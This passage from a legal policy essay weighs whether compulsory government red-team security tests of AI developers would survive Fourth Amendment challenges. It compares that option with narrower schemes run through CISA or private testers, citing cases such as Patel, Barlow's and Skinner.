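*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made that exception hard to extend. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards), and it held that hotels did not qualify, despite the many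 rules they have to follow.

AI developers are a weaker candidate than hotels because far fewer rules apply to them. A lawyer could argue that stolen model weights might be more dangerous than anything in a scrapyard, and the Court in *Patel* did consider whether an industry poses a clear and significant risk to the public. But the government would also have to show that asking a judge first would defeat the purpose of the test. Asking first usually would not, because a judge can issue a warrant for a surprise test without telling the company.

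A compulsory law should therefore require a warrant or a hearing before each test. It could satisfy *Barlow's* with a schedule, such as one test every two years for each developer in the top tier. The RAND plan's tiers would help because they are neutral criteria.

A red team test is also more intrusive than the inspections in these cases. A safety inspector walks through a workshop and looks at the machines, whereas a red team deceives employees, takes over their accounts and doesn't know in advance which systems it will reach. A court might accept a warrant that fixed the permitted methods, target systems and stopping conditions, but no precedent settles this. A warrant against the developer would not automatically cover the data centre's owner. Customers would have a separate claim, since their messages reveal far more than a hotel register does.

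Making the tests compulsory would weaken other legal arguments too. Soldiers could take part only if Congress expressly exempted the tests from the Posse Comitatus Act. If a test wrecked a training run, the government could no longer argue that the developer had accepted the risk.

Congress could avoid much of this by ordering developers to hire testers themselves, as Australia usually does. The Fourth Amendment could still apply. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although it found the tests reasonable. But a developer would have much less to object to if it chose its own testers and kept its customers' data away from the government.

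### The case for a narrower law

Congress may not need to involve NSA or the military. CISA can already help companies on request, so a shorter statute could give it more testers, clear rules on customers' data and a way to pay for damage. That statute would not have to address Cyber Command's missing powers or how the CFAA applies to the military, and customers would not have to trust an agency whose main work is intercepting communications.

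A still narrower law would leave the testing to private firms. In Britain's CBEST programme, commercial testers attack important live systems under official supervision. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further and generally requires the most important financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years. The firms arrange the tests themselves, mostly with outside specialists, and no intelligence agency has to enter their networks.

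Supporters of a wider law would reply that banks mainly fear criminals, while AI developers expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, which have far greater resources. In the 2025 case, Canada's defence minister similarly argued that CSE could respond to threats that commercial security companies don't know about, and the Intelligence Commissioner accepted this as a reasonable ground for CSE's help. A written briefing may also be a poor substitute for an operator who has spent years studying how a particular foreign service works. And CISA has lost so many staff that a law relying on it alone might produce very few tests.

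The point about staff supports giving CISA more money. The point about intelligence is better, but it supports lending CISA a few NSA specialists more than giving NSA a separate power. It supports a separate power for Cyber Command even less, because Cyber Command's special experience is in operations abroad. Many private testers also hold security clearances, so the government could brief them on some of what NSA knows.

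Nobody has shown publicly how much classified knowledge improves a network test. Congress could find out by having a cleared commercial team and a CISA team with NSA specialists separately attack the same developer's systems, then comparing their findings. If the CISA team reached the model weights by a route the commercial team had missed, the case for involving NSA would be much stronger.
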